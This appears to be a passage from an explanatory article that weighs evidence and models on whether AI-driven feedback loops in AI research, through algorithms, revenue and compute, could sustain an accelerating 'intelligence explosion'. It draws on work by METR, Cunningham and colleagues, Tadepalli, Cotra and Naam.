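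Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains in work that AI can check with few resources, such as making models run faster or getting better answers out of a finished model. Testing a new model design takes many more. They suggest that labs record which kinds of algorithms benefit most from AI. If nearly all the gains came from one kind, that would be a reason to expect the acceleration to fade.

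### Acceleration on easily checked tasks

The feedback loop could also keep getting stronger without AI becoming much more useful outside AI research. A model that is excellent at optimising code can improve the next model's ability to optimise code, even if neither can run a hospital or judge a legal dispute. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms and are all the loop needs, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output.

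They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. It could still have large effects, such as solutions to old problems in mathematics or new materials found through computational chemistry, while progress in messier fields remained slow. Narrow progress might also become broad if a system optimising algorithms discovered a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

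Anthropic's acceleration could be of this kind, because METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Some evidence from other labs suggests that benchmarks give too favourable a picture. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October, the length of the tasks that AI could complete in OpenAI's own work at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's time horizon predicted. Naam used little data from Anthropic, which has published less detail, so the comparison doesn't show that METR was wrong about Anthropic.

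The slow growth in Naam's comparison is especially relevant because the tasks were research tasks inside AI labs. If models are improving quickly on benchmarks but more slowly at real research, capability gains add less research effort than benchmark scores suggest, and the narrow loop itself would be weaker.

### Revenue, chips and data

The condition described so far assumes that compute and data stay fixed. In practice, there is also a feedback loop through revenue: better models bring in money, which labs spend on chips and data that make the next models better. Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) developed a general theory of networks of such loops, in which several inputs grow together and each helps the others grow. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI and find that the loops' strengths add up, so progress can sustain its own acceleration even if every loop is too weak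 to do so by itself.

They don't estimate the economic loops, but a rough calculation shows how much these could matter. They report that the leading labs' revenue has grown about threefold a year. With ECI growing 14 points a year, that is about 8 per cent more revenue per point. The calculation assumes that all of this revenue growth comes from better models, that labs' yearly additions to their compute rise in proportion to revenue, and that compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort. It leaves out data.

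| Loop | Rough strength |
|---|---|
| Better models do more research, which improves algorithms | 0.19 |
| Better models earn revenue, which buys compute for training | 0.51 |
| Better models earn revenue, which buys compute for research | 0.34 |
| Total | 1.04 |

The total is just above the threshold, and most of it comes from revenue. But revenue also grows because more companies learn to use existing models. If better models cause only half of revenue growth, the total falls to about 0.6.

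Labs also pay for much of their computing with investors' money. This could make the loop stronger than revenue implies, since investors may pay now for capabilities they expect later. It could also make the loop less reliable, because investors can change their minds much faster than customers stop using a product.

Economic loops are slower than the loop through algorithms. Chan and colleagues explain that a lab can put a better model to work on research almost immediately, whereas more or better chips depend on manufacturing and construction that take years. Even if AI sped up chip design, production would still have to wait for factories. Local opposition can add further delays. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that it led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

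The evidence of feedback is much weaker for the economy as a whole. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that the paper cites, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. Growth that small won't pay for many more chips, so for now any strong economic feedback has to come through AI companies' own revenue and funding.

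### More researchers or more capable ones

The September condition measures capability with a single number. Tadepalli's model separates efficiency (how much research AI produces per unit of compute) from capability (the share of research tasks AI can do), and requires a return to research effort above 1 for both.

Progress in capability alone is not enough to sustain the acceleration. Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to run AI equivalent to 9,000 more. Once AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the lab can already use all of this labour productively. Automating another 5 per cent of tasks adds nothing, because it only spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. The lab needs more efficient AI before further automation can help.

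Progress eventually accelerates by itself in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. That share is zero in the fifth of simulations where efficiency grows slowest and 85 per cent in the fifth where it grows fastest. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration occurs, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together.

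The 49 per cent is not a forecast, because the model leaves out the compute that labs need for experiments and training and so can't show whether a compute shortage would prevent an acceleration. The 49 per cent also includes very slow accelerations. At Tadepalli's central estimate of 1.07 for the return to efficiency, a lab that doubled the total amount of research it had ever done would see the growth rate rise by only about 5 per cent in the long run, which an outside observer could hardly distinguish from steady growth.

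Tadepalli's results are compatible with the September calibration because the two describe different times. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop has been since early 2025, when AI could do only part of the research. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate if efficiency and capability kept responding to research as they have so far. A loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration today can become strong enough as AI takes over more tasks.

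Cunningham and colleagues note that a lab whose models run more cheaply can put more agents to work on research, which adds a second feedback loop. This loop may be weak at the moment. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents stopped finding improvements after a few thousand dollars of spending. If that is typical, a lab gains little from running more copies of the same agent.

### Simulating the path after full automation

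Eth and Davidson's analysis and Davidson and Houlden's later simulations start from when AI can do all AI research. Their results depend heavily on r, for which Davidson and Houlden use a central value of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Under the idea production function, values of r within that range imply very different outcomes. Suppose there is no crowding (λ = 1), chips are fixed, and the first doubling of efficiency after full automation takes four months. If r is 0.4, the next doubling takes more than 11 months, so progress slows. If r is 1.2, it takes 3.6 months, and if r is 3.6, it takes 2.4 months. At the high end, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within about ten months, which no real lab could achieve, because experiments take time and algorithms must have some limit. Simulations therefore also have to assume how much room for improvement is left.

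Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary and that the gains from automation hadn't yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably approaching it.

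These simulations don't predict when full automation will arrive. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's ratings of its own research and concluded that Claude would lead that research by mid-2027 and could be close to automating all of it by the end of that year. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028, a forecast that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Either forecast could come true without an acceleration if the return to research effort is below 1.

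### Cotra's extrapolation

In a post on 6 November 2026, Cotra argued that a naive extrapolation from METR's finding leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that METR is right about the size and cause of the acceleration. It builds on Cotra's estimate that AI has already made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast, and assumes that AI will speed them up further as models improve.

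A faster lab uses up easy improvements sooner, so AI has to speed up researchers by more and more just to hold the doubled pace. Progress slows again if that speed-up stops growing, and accelerates further if it grows faster than needed.

One observed doubling isn't enough to tell which of these will happen. The table shows three hypothetical paths for a lab whose pace has just doubled from one year's worth of progress per year to two. On the second and third paths, the pace increases at the start and again after every further two years' worth of progress.

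| What happens to the pace | Progress in the next 12 months, in years at the old pace |
|---|---|
| It stays at 2 | 2 |
| It rises by 1 each time, to 3, then 4, then 5 | 3.3 |
| It doubles each time, to 4, then 8, then 16 | No limit |

Only the third path leads to anything like superintelligence within a year. On that path, each block of progress takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into 12 months. Anthropic's scores up to October 2026 are compatible with all three paths. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, which would count against the first path but wouldn't distinguish the second from the third.

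The tenfold estimate also assumes that Anthropic's compute for experiments stayed on its old trend. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* argues that the company had reason to give its researchers much more. If it did, AI didn't have to make the researchers ten times as fast to double the pace. The extrapolation would then start from a weaker feedback loop, and the lab would need to keep getting more chips to sustain the acceleration.

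Cotra calls the extrapolation naive and doesn't present it as a settled forecast. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes Cotra as saying that the debate most urgently needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Other forecasters have nevertheless moved in the same direction. Mother Jones reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027. Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* gives a somewhat less than 50 per cent chance that a superintelligence able to automate all AI research will arrive in 2027, and warns against treating its arrival that year as the baseline.

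### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

By contrast, the futurist Ramez Naam argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

If "5 to 10 times" refers to the product in the September condition, that product is between 0.1 and 0.2. This is much lower than the 0.56 from Cunningham and colleagues' figures, but the top of the range is close to the 0.19 that results from counting labour as a third of research effort. The disagreement may therefore come mostly from how much a faster workforce adds to total research effort.

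METR's later finding provides a rough test of Naam's range. A loop with a product between 0.1 and 0.2 would eventually make progress only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast as without AI. METR's central estimate is that AI was already making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, so Naam's range looks too low for Anthropic. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3 times. With 80 per cent of that due to AI, AI would have sped up progress about 1.2 times, which fits Naam's range. If AI labour accounts for only about 44 per cent of a doubling, as Tadepalli's argument about compute implies, the factor is about 1.3, just above Naam's range.

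Naam's case is therefore harder to defend than it was in September, but METR's finding doesn't refute it. Naam's later essay on the use of AI at OpenAI and Google strengthens the claim that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice, but it doesn't show how much faster those companies' models are improving, which a direct test of the loop would require.

### Looking back at a forecast from 2025

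In August 2025, METR published a small pilot study that asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029. Effective compute combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues report that the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance and the median superforecaster gave 8 per cent.

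An ECI point represents a fixed proportional increase in effective compute, so doubling the index's growth rate roughly doubles the growth rate in the question. METR estimates that Anthropic had reached that doubling little more than a year after the pilot. Both forecasts now look low, especially the superforecasters', but neither has been proved wrong. Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's public index, which showed no similar acceleration as of September 2026. Going from double to triple the old growth rate would also require a larger speed-up of researchers than the first doubling did, because the easiest improvements would run out sooner.
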